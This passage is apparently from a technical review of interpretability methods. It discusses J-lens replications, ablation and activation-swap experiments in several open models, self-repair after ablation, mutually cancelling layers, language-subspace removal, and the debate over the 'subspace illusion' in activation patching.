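When Claude calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Nanda adds that different intermediate results were readable in separate bands of layers, in the order the calculation requires, and that the same bands appeared when the researchers estimated the directions by subtracting average activations. The order is therefore less likely to be a product of the J-lens, but the model may not use the numbers that are readable.

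### Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. They had to write new test questions that this weaker model could answer.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
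| Concepts shared across languages | Recurred, both for reading and for swapping |
| Prompts with typing errors | Recurred |
| Word association | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the answer beat swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry | Failed to replicate |
| Arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

Nanda counts word association as a success because the test accepted only one answer per question, and related words ranked much higher than others.

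In two-step recall, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, as the shared-direction explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are related in the way that explanation describes. For poetry and arithmetic, Nanda suggests that an experimental error or the model's lower ability may have caused the failure.

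These explanations are plausible, and Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. But the three tests that most clearly require several steps all gave negative or ambiguous results. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that Qwen has concepts the J-lens can read and influence than that Qwen uses those concepts for multi-step reasoning.

A later test on the same model is more encouraging. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) swapped the intermediate result in two-step questions and got the predicted new answer in 47 of 90 cases (52%). The swap succeeded nearly as often as Qwen answered correctly without intervention (63%). This comparison doesn't show how well swapping the final answer would have worked.

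Experiments on teaching models new facts also suggest that the second step of a two-step question depends on the intermediate the model represents at the first. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested whether models that had learned a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, could use it to answer a question about the new country. Restoring the old country's representation at the intermediate step lowered the success rate from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31. In models that had learned the fact badly, repairing only the intermediate also repaired their answers to two-step questions.

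### The position of the intermediate

Zahedi and colleagues tested where in a prompt a swap has to take place. They asked Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model, two-step questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The J-lens ranked "Texas" highly at the token "Dallas" from layer 6. Swapping Texas for California at that token in layer 21 changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). Across their two-step questions, swaps at the city's token could redirect 92% to 98% of answers.

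"Texas" was also readable at the last token of the prompt, just before "Austin" appeared, but swapping it there did not redirect the answer. The model apparently used only one of the two places where it represented the intermediate. This counts somewhat against the shared-direction explanation, because if that explanation were right, adding California at the last token should have moved the output towards Sacramento. But the result isn't decisive, since J-lens directions were poor at changing the output from the last token even when Zahedi and colleagues pushed directly towards the desired answer. Those pushes worked reliably only from a certain layer onward, which ranged from 22 to 30 depending on the task.

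On simpler one-step questions where the prompt named a country and the model had to give its capital, swapping the country at its own token produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs at the best layer, while equal-sized edits in random directions never did. The swaps moved the activation by only 1% to 5% of its length, and when one failed, the model kept its original answer. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the successful swaps.

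The same method failed almost completely when the model had to give a word's opposite or translate it into French. J-lens swaps succeeded in at most 1% of cases, while copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new word worked in 80% to 88%. The activation therefore contained the necessary information, but the J-lens didn't capture it. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked a word only about 200th at that word's own token, and it tended to do worse for words with many meanings. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts preserves a word's consistent effects, so a name like "Japan" is captured better than "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary database they used.

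A failed J-lens swap is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. Ablating J-lens directions would probably miss the same concepts, so a model that can still do a task after the ablation may be relying on concepts the J-lens doesn't capture, rather than doing the task automatically.

### Passing on an answer or computing with it

Swaps raise a similar problem to the logic subspace, which might compute a verdict or only carry one. If researchers transplant an activation from another prompt and the model gives that prompt's answer, the activation may have contained an intermediate result, but it may just as well have contained the finished answer, which later layers passed on.

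*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a transplant that distinguishes these cases. He and Wu trained a small language model (6.9 million parameters) whose modules can exchange information only through a shared channel. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two.

The model answers a prompt that puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The transplant comes from a second prompt, which puts Bill in the kitchen with the football. He and Wu transplant the first module's message, and each possible use of it leads to a different answer:

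| What the second module does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on the other prompt's answer | Kitchen |
| Takes "Bill" from it and looks up where Bill is | Hospital |

Their four main models gave the third kind of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without a transplant. Switching off the channel had lowered accuracy on such questions by 69 to 78 points, but it would also have done so if the channel had carried finished answers. He and Wu also found two models that differed only in their training data, had the same accuracy, and gave the same results under ablation and an ordinary swap. The new transplant showed that one passed on answers while the other combined the message with its own memory.

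These models are tiny, and He and Wu designed them so that information had no other route. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) applied a similar test to two Ouro models, general language models that run the same layers several times. The questions required the model to find the right box and then report its colour. The experimenters transplanted queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads from.

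Between 45% and 49% of answers gave the colour that the other prompt's box had in the current prompt, as we would expect if the queries carried the intermediate result. Only 7% to 13% gave the other prompt's answer, below the 25% expected by chance. Another 26% to 36% gave the colour at the list position where the other prompt's answer had been, so the queries don't seem to encode only the box. The redirection didn't appear on natural questions.

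A similar design could test Nanda's rival explanation. Researchers could add a fictional fact to the prompt, such as that Japan has moved its capital to Osaka, and then swap France for Japan. If the model looks up the capital after the swap, it should answer "Osaka", whereas shared directions for Japan and Tokyo should still favour "Tokyo". Researchers would first need to check that the intact model can use the fictional fact.

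### Removing only a fraction of a concept

A J-lens direction approximates a concept's true direction, and Nanda warns that ablating it may remove only a fraction of the concept. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, for example, 51% of the concept remains, which may be enough to keep task accuracy high.

Subtracting more than the full amount can remove the rest of the concept, but it also magnifies the effect of the error in the direction. In this example, bringing the concept to zero requires subtracting about twice the normal amount, which adds an unrelated component 1.02 times as large as the concept was. If accuracy then falls, either the missing concept or the added component could be the cause.

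Nanda's group ran into this problem in Qwen. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" or "this sentence". The team pushed activations away from these tokens while Qwen responded to puns, poems and requests for wordplay, and Qwen recognised the context less often. For example, when it was told that "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of noticing the pun.

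Ablating the same directions had little effect, so an experimenter who tried only ablation might have concluded that the directions did nothing. The stronger intervention isn't conclusive either, because the team used only six prompts and increased the strength until just before the text became incoherent. Nanda calls the results preliminary and notes that it is always hard to rule out that such interventions just break the model.

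The restriction to single tokens also limits what an ablation can remove. If a model splits 22 into two digits, the J-lens has no direction for twenty-two, although the model may well represent it as a single concept. Butlin and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, which is that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" each have their own direction, so removing one may leave the others.

### Ablations in three open models

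In September 2026, Wang and Reid published ablation results that include more of the details missing from the commentaries. They compared Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 ordinary layers, with two models that reuse layers. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a block of four layers 16 times in their tests. For each model, they took questions it had answered correctly (36 for Qwen, 42 for Ouro and 28 for Huginn) and counted how many it still answered correctly after an ablation.

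They first removed a single J-lens direction, the one for the question's argument (the concept it asks about, such as a country), for the answer, or for an unrelated word. They also tried removing the ten directions that best reconstructed the activation at each layer and token.

| Directions removed | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument concept | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
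| Answer word | 53% | 19% | 0% |
| Ten active directions | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Ten random-word directions | 97% | 88% | 93% |

Removing an unrelated word never changed an answer, so removing the argument concept clearly does more. But neither control matches the size of the change to the activations. Unrelated and random words are probably almost inactive in these prompts, whereas Wang and Reid chose the ten active directions by how much of each activation they explain.

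The size of the change may also explain part of the difference between the models. The best 50 J-lens directions account for an average of 4.3% of the variance in Qwen, 10.2% in Huginn and 21.5% in Ouro. Removing ten of them probably disturbs the two looped models much more than it does Qwen.

In Qwen, 64% of answers survived the removal of ten active directions at every layer of the workspace, compared with 72% when the argument concept was removed (a difference of three questions) and 53% when the answer word was removed. So the strongest J-space contents aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for the answer. Either the surviving answers rely on information outside those ten directions, or the ablation left enough of the relevant concepts for the model to use.

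Wang and Reid didn't compare these losses with losses on routine tasks such as predicting ordinary text. Their ablations therefore support the claim that J-lens directions matter for answering questions, but don't test the more striking claim about Claude, that removing these directions selectively impairs reasoning.

In Qwen, their swaps changed a larger share of answers than their ablation of the argument concept. 42% of the 192 swaps produced the answer that the new concept implied, while the ablation made Qwen miss 28% of the 36 questions it had answered correctly. The two tests used different sets of trials, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But the difference makes sense if a partly removed concept can still guide the answer until a stronger concept replaces it.

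Swaps produced the predicted answer in 38% of cases in Ouro and 13% in Huginn. Huginn's rate was low partly because it answered only 44% of the original questions correctly. Swaps between numbers always failed in both looped models. Doubling the swap strength in Ouro reduced the success rate from 38% to 7%, so a stronger edit is not necessarily a better test. Timing also mattered. When Wang and Reid removed the argument concept only during Ouro's second loop, no answers changed, because later loops rebuilt the concept (a form of self-repair).

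Another independent test found that the J-lens doesn't work well in every model. On GPT-2, it was worse than the simpler logit lens at identifying the model's next token in all 11 layers tested of the 124-million-parameter version, and in 22 of 23 layers of the 355-million-parameter version. It was also worse at identifying tokens further ahead. The test was small, with 60 evaluation prompts and at first only 30 text sequences for building the lens, although using 150 made little difference. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a reason to check the J-lens in each new model before ablating what it finds, but it is weak evidence about larger models, and the test included no ablations or swaps.

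### A workspace or a set of useful directions

The theory of the global neuronal workspace, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, inspired Anthropic's search. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work independently, and a system with limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them. The theory is about consciousness, but its claims about how information is shared can be tested separately.

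They see the J-space as a close parallel. It holds concepts that the model can report, many parts of the network read from it and write to it, and one concept can serve several kinds of task. It is also selective. For example, language models track the number of characters in a line to predict where it will end, but this count enters the J-space only when a task explicitly requires it. On this reading, ablating the J-space impairs flexible reasoning because the model can no longer share intermediate results, while routine processes continue because they don't depend on that sharing.

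Dehaene and Naccache also describe important differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. In the brain, information competes for entry to the workspace and enters in an all-or-nothing way. In later analyses of Claude, the J-space quickly settled on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but Dehaene and Naccache say all-or-nothing entry has not yet been fully demonstrated. The J-space also has no dedicated neurons, because its directions run through the same units that carry everything else. And a single pass through the model lacks feedback loops like those that sustain activity in the brain.

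The workspace's capacity is also uncertain. Anthropic's researchers first estimated that it could hold about 25 concepts, many more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Further analysis suggested that these concepts often belong to the same idea, and that there are only about six distinct ideas across all layers. When Wang and Reid asked their three models to remember lists of words, the J-lens recovered only 0.7 to 2.4 words on average, and a different way of reading the same activations roughly doubled these numbers. They conclude that such figures measure what the method can detect rather than what the model remembers. The J-lens can't detect a concept that the model holds but isn't currently using, so an ablation based on it would leave that concept untouched.

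In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these representations form a unified system. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little interaction between the two groups. Ablating the whole J-space would impair many kinds of flexible reasoning whether or not the representations form a unified system.

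Evidence of shared machinery would have to come from other findings, such as attention heads that copy J-space contents from one token to another. Anthropic's researchers found heads that, on average, copy these contents more faithfully than they copy other information. Each head could still carry only a fragment of the J-space, so Butlin and colleagues would find the case more convincing if individual heads carried more of it, and more accurately.

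## When suppression does nothing, helps, or misleads

An ablation can leave accuracy unchanged even when the model normally uses the removed part, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, the ablation may leave some of it behind, or a later layer may compute it again. Some ablations raise accuracy. An edit that changes the answer may do so through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

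### Why removing a useful part can have no effect

When two directions, A and B, carry the same information, removing either one alone may cost no accuracy, while removing both costs, say, 60 points. If L stands for the accuracy lost, the sign of this kind of redundancy is

L(A and B) > L(A) + L(B)

Removing one part at a time cannot reveal an effect that appears only when parts are removed together. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

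Incomplete removal can give the same null result even when there is only one copy of the information. Removing a slightly wrong direction can leave half of a concept in place, as in the J-lens example, and that half may be enough for the later layers. Complete removal can also fail if the model rebuilds the information afterwards, as Ouro did in its later loops.

Further measurements can help to separate these cases:

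| Why accuracy didn't fall | What an experimenter could look for |
|---|---|
| A second copy | Probes still read the information at the edited layer, and removing both copies lowers accuracy |
| Incomplete removal | Probes read a weaker version, and a better-aimed edit lowers accuracy |
| Later recomputation | Probes fail just after the edit but succeed some layers later, and repeating the edit there lowers accuracy |
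| The model doesn't use the information | None of these further edits lowers accuracy more than a matched control does |

Some null results only reflect an insensitive test, such as one that the model passes by a wide margin. Small samples can also hide an effect. Removing an unrelated word changed none of Qwen's 36 answers in Wang and Reid's experiment, but the true failure rate could still have been as high as 8% (at 95% confidence).

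### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early measurements of recovery after an ablation. They tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as which sport a particular athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts.

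They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-ranked next word. The total effect is how much that score changes after the ablation, once all the later layers have responded. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that depend on the removed output.

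In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer contributed 2 points to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer, which contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the preferred word but lowered it less after the ablation. Attention accounted for more of the recovery when earlier layers were ablated, while by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

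An earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate when trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define self-repair as

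self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found it in many late heads, but it was usually partial and varied a great deal from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

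Some of this repair comes from the way the model rescales the stream before computing the final scores, and not from any later head or neuron. An ablation usually makes the stream shorter, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the final stream is (6, 8), and the score of the right word is ten times the first coordinate divided by the vector's length, which gives 10 × 6/10 = 6. If one head wrote (2, 1) of this total, removing its output leaves (4, 7), which has a length of 8.06 and gives a score of 4.96. Dividing by the old length of 10 would have given a score of 4, so rescaling recovers nearly half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

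Much of the remaining repair often came from a few neurons that had been lowering the right word's score and now lowered it less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Different prompts involved different neurons, so an experimenter can't find them once and remove them in every later test.

Backup heads can also compensate for an ablation. When researchers ablate the heads that copy a name into GPT-2's answer, heads in later layers start to copy it instead. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that many heads can respond to the same signal that a task needs doing, and that the first head to do the task switches the signal off. If so, ablating that head leaves the signal on for the others. They also note that some heads with basic functions don't seem to have backups.

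These figures don't transfer directly to the reasoning experiments because they measure the score of the next word in factual recall and ordinary text, not accuracy on multi-step problems. Ablating a subspace of the residual stream also removes what every earlier component wrote to it, so later layers have to rebuild the information from other directions or other tokens, which may be harder.

### Layers that reverse the previous layer's output

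*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that layers partly cancel one another even without ablation. The paper compares what adjacent layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. If each layer only added new content, the cosine between their outputs should be near zero or positive. In five of seven model families it averaged about −0.2, and it fell as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and developed during pretraining.

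The reversal affects only some directions. The researchers calculated how a layer would respond to a small change along each direction that the previous layer had written to most strongly. For many directions the response was close to −1, the value that cancels the change completely. For others it was about 0.5, which strengthens the change.

This gives another reason for a null result. Suppose one layer writes 1 along some direction and the next layer adds −1, leaving 0. If an experimenter removes the 1, the next layer has nothing to cancel and the stream still ends at 0 along that direction, even though the next layer may normally use the information before removing it. This could matter especially for mathematics problems, because numbers and punctuation were among the tokens with the most reversals.

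When Patrawala and colleagues cancelled a layer's entire output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output, which could compensate for it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that cancelling a whole layer puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that ordinary self-repair may explain the response. Self-repair and the reversal between adjacent layers probably have at least partly different causes, since GPT-2 shows self-repair without the reversal.

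### Better reasoning after removing language-specific activity

An ablation can also improve a model's answers. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed language-specific activity from ten open models and tested them on mathematics problems in eleven languages. Average accuracy rose for all ten models.

They found the language subspace from 7,500 translated mathematics problems, much as Punglia and colleagues did, and used the same formula to subtract a fraction λ of each prompt activation's component in that subspace. In the main experiments, λ was at most 0.4 in the middle layers. They used negative values in the upper layers to strengthen the language component again.

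The main mathematics test was MGSM, which has 250 school problems in each language. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points across models, with a mean gain of 1.7. Zhao and colleagues also used XWinograd, which tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous expression refers to, and M-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest MGSM gains, and two others.

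| Model | MGSM | XWinograd | M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6% → 80.0% | 83.1% → 84.8% | 71.2% → 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8% → 70.8% | 68.1% → 74.0% | 61.3% → 63.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3% → 84.6% | 86.8% → 88.2% | 76.3% → 79.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7% → 48.2% | 63.9% → 65.5% | 48.5% → 52.5% |

The choice of layer affected the answer's language more than its accuracy. Removing the language component from most early and middle layers improved accuracy and left the output language stable. Removing it from the upper layers made models much less likely to reason and answer in the language of the question, so Zhao and colleagues restored it in those layers.

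#### How large is the real gain?

The consistency across ten models is impressive, but the individual gains are small, and chance differences are not negligible. For example, the study reports two sets of MGSM results for the unedited Qwen2.5-3B, with averages of 56.4% and 55.8% and Japanese scores of 59.6% and 56.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also chose the intervention strengths by grid search. If they searched on the same problems they report, some of the gain comes from picking the luckiest setting. If the intervention does nothing and the average score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 25 independent settings will look about 1 point better than the unedited model. Real settings resemble one another, so the bias would be smaller, but several reported MGSM gains are only about 1 point.

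Another result makes luck a less likely explanation for the whole effect. In the three models they examined more closely, accuracy rose as they removed more of the language component and fell as they amplified it. A lucky setting wouldn't produce a steady trend in both directions. (The harm from amplification could still be general damage.)

The comparisons with the unedited model and with further training leave open whether the language subspace is special. A better control would be to remove a random subspace of the same rank, with the same search over strengths. One of the further-training conditions also seems to have been tested on far fewer than MGSM's 250 problems per language. In that condition, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions, and its MGSM scores are all multiples of ten, which would be very unlikely with 250 problems.

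#### Separate systems or interference?

Zhao and colleagues take the gains as evidence that models can separate reasoning from language. The gains support a narrower claim, that some language-related activity at its normal strength was interfering with reasoning. Reducing that interference could improve performance whether or not the model handles reasoning and language separately.

Their own measurements suggest one way the interference could arise. After the ablation, activations for other languages moved towards those for English, and at higher ablation strengths the models increasingly answered in English. A switch to English output can't explain the main results, because restoring the language component in the upper layers kept the output language about as consistent as before. But the middle layers may have processed each problem in a more English-like form. If a model is best at mathematics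 in English, such processing would raise its scores without showing that its reasoning is independent of language.

The gains in English are harder to explain this way. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 73% to 78% on the English part of XWinograd, although the ablation appeared to leave its English activations largely unchanged in the researchers' two-dimensional plots. Such plots can miss small shifts that matter. Part of the gain may instead have come from the choice of settings or from an effect of the ablation unrelated to language.

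Showing that reasoning is separate from language would also require reasoning to survive without the language component, but a λ of 0.4 leaves 60% of that component in place at each edited layer. Edits at five layers would leave only about 8% if no layer added any back, but later layers probably do add some back. A stronger test would remove the component completely, use probes to check that it was gone, and measure accuracy again. For a double dissociation, researchers would also need to find a component whose removal harms reasoning but leaves the model's command of each language intact.

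### The subspace illusion

An effect in the expected direction can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) studied patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. A patch can work through an unused route like the one considered for the logic subspace. In that example, they would call p disconnected because it differs between two kinds of prompt but no later layer uses it, and q dormant because it is always 0 but would affect later layers if it changed. The model gets its answer from some other part of the network.

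The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and the mixed direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The activation's component along v is 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B. Replacing A's component with B's means subtracting 1.41v, which equals (1, 1), from A's activation, leaving (0, −1).

| What the patch takes from B | Activation on A afterwards | What later layers receive from q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
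| p only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| q only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both p and q | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The amount along v | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the patch along v affects the later layers. It uses the difference in p to set q to a value that never occurs naturally. If the later layers treat a negative q as a sign of B, the model gives B's answer, and v appears to store that answer. Yet replacing both coordinates, which also replaces everything along v, has no effect.

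#### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seems to play little part in the task.

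The researchers used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by gradient descent, to look for the position of the name in two places. One was this MLP and the other was the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. Their main measure was the average fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one:

1 − (lead after the patch / lead before it)

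A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average. The table's last column gives the share of prompts on which the patch put the wrong name ahead.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in the lead | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
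| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halved the lead, while patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. Most of that direction's effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of it that cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test.

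They also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights, whose output they used only to calculate the patch. Patching along this direction lowered the lead even more, so the MLP's position in the network seems to matter more than anything it has learned. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions that changed which fact the model recalled, such as the city a landmark is in.

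MLPs are especially prone to this illusion because they have so many disconnected directions. The layer-8 MLP has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on its output.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered an earlier version of the paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Geiger is also an author of the later version.) They accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They think the directions reflect the ordinary way networks spread information over many units, and that a good method should discover them.

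They test the definition on a network with one input, x, and three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a genuine direction. Part of that direction is disconnected, because raising the third unit and lowering the second by half as much leaves the output unchanged. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Suppose x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5. Patching the full direction changes the output to 5, but patching the remaining part changes it only to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject (0, 0, 1).

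This example depends on the length of the remaining part. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. If we first rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patch changes the output to 5 and the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. Their broader point still holds, because the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, and a test with only one output can't distinguish the two directions.

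Wu and colleagues question how strong the effects in the experiments were. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets about 91.6% of these sentences right, so they think the search failed to find anything relevant. They also point out that the right name's lead over the wrong one can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiments on facts in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

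The objection about single pairs is a good one. The low rate of reversals is weaker evidence, because several components share this task and changing one of them may not be enough. In their reply, Wu and colleagues found a direction in the combined output of one layer's attention heads that reversed about 48% of answers, but directions found in each head separately reversed none.

The best reason to think that GPT-2 doesn't normally use the direction is that replacing the activations of all the MLP's neurons didn't push the model towards the wrong name. The replacement values occur together on a real prompt, so the MLP seems to carry little of the signal. In the three-unit network, replacing the whole hidden layer does change the output, though it's debatable which direction in that layer is the real one.

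### From patching to ablation

Ablating v also activates q, but only half as strongly as patching v does, so a drop in accuracy may come from this false signal. Grant and colleagues use "hidden pathway" for any neuron, direction or subcircuit that is normally inactive but affects behaviour under an intervention, which covers both cases.

Such an ablation can look convincing. In the three-unit network, removing the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. The third unit still holds x, but the second unit now contributes −x, which cancels it exactly. Keeping only the mixed direction leaves (x/2, x/2, 0), and the output is still x, so the direction appears both necessary and sufficient.

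If the later layers are linear and add no constant, the intact output is the sum of what the subspace produces and what everything outside it produces. So when the subspace alone reproduces the intact output, the contributions from outside it must cancel to zero.

That weakens one argument for the logic subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found in Qwen3-8B, namely that a false signal would cancel the true one only by coincidence. They searched for a subspace that reproduces the intact model's answers when only that subspace is retained. To the extent that later layers behave linearly, such a search also favours cancellation.

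The illusion is less likely here because the subspace is in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because all later computation depends on the stream, so no connection can carry the real signal around the edit. The stream also lacks the thousands of disconnected directions that an MLP must have. The illusion is still possible, though, since it occurs in the three-unit network, where everything also passes through a single hidden layer.

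Other parts of the argument don't apply to ablation. The illusion is most convincing in patching because the patch makes the model produce the answer researchers predicted, whereas in ablation they usually predict only that the model will fail.

The risk of this illusion also depends on how the direction is chosen. Gradient descent can add a dormant part to a direction because doing so increases the effect. Subtracting the average activations of two groups of prompts can't do this, because a dormant coordinate has the same value in both groups and cancels out. In the two-coordinate example, the difference between A and B is (2, 0), which lies entirely along p, and ablating it would do nothing. Directions found this way shouldn't produce the illusion, though they have other faults, such as picking up prompt length or vocabulary.

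Liu and Chen provide some evidence on how often optimised searches go wrong. In their models with artificial pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, 81% to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search on the "he" or "she" task worked mainly through those pathways. In an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, they kept the search away from one component of the genuine subspace, and none of its 2,232 successes relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. So optimised searches readily find and use hidden pathways that have been planted, but natural pathways of this kind may be rare.

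Researchers could check the logic subspace fairly simply by subtracting the average activation for invalid arguments from the average for valid ones at layer 22, then ablating that single direction. If accuracy again fell to chance, a dormant route would be a poor explanation. If accuracy stayed high, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might encode the verdict along a second direction that the averages missed.
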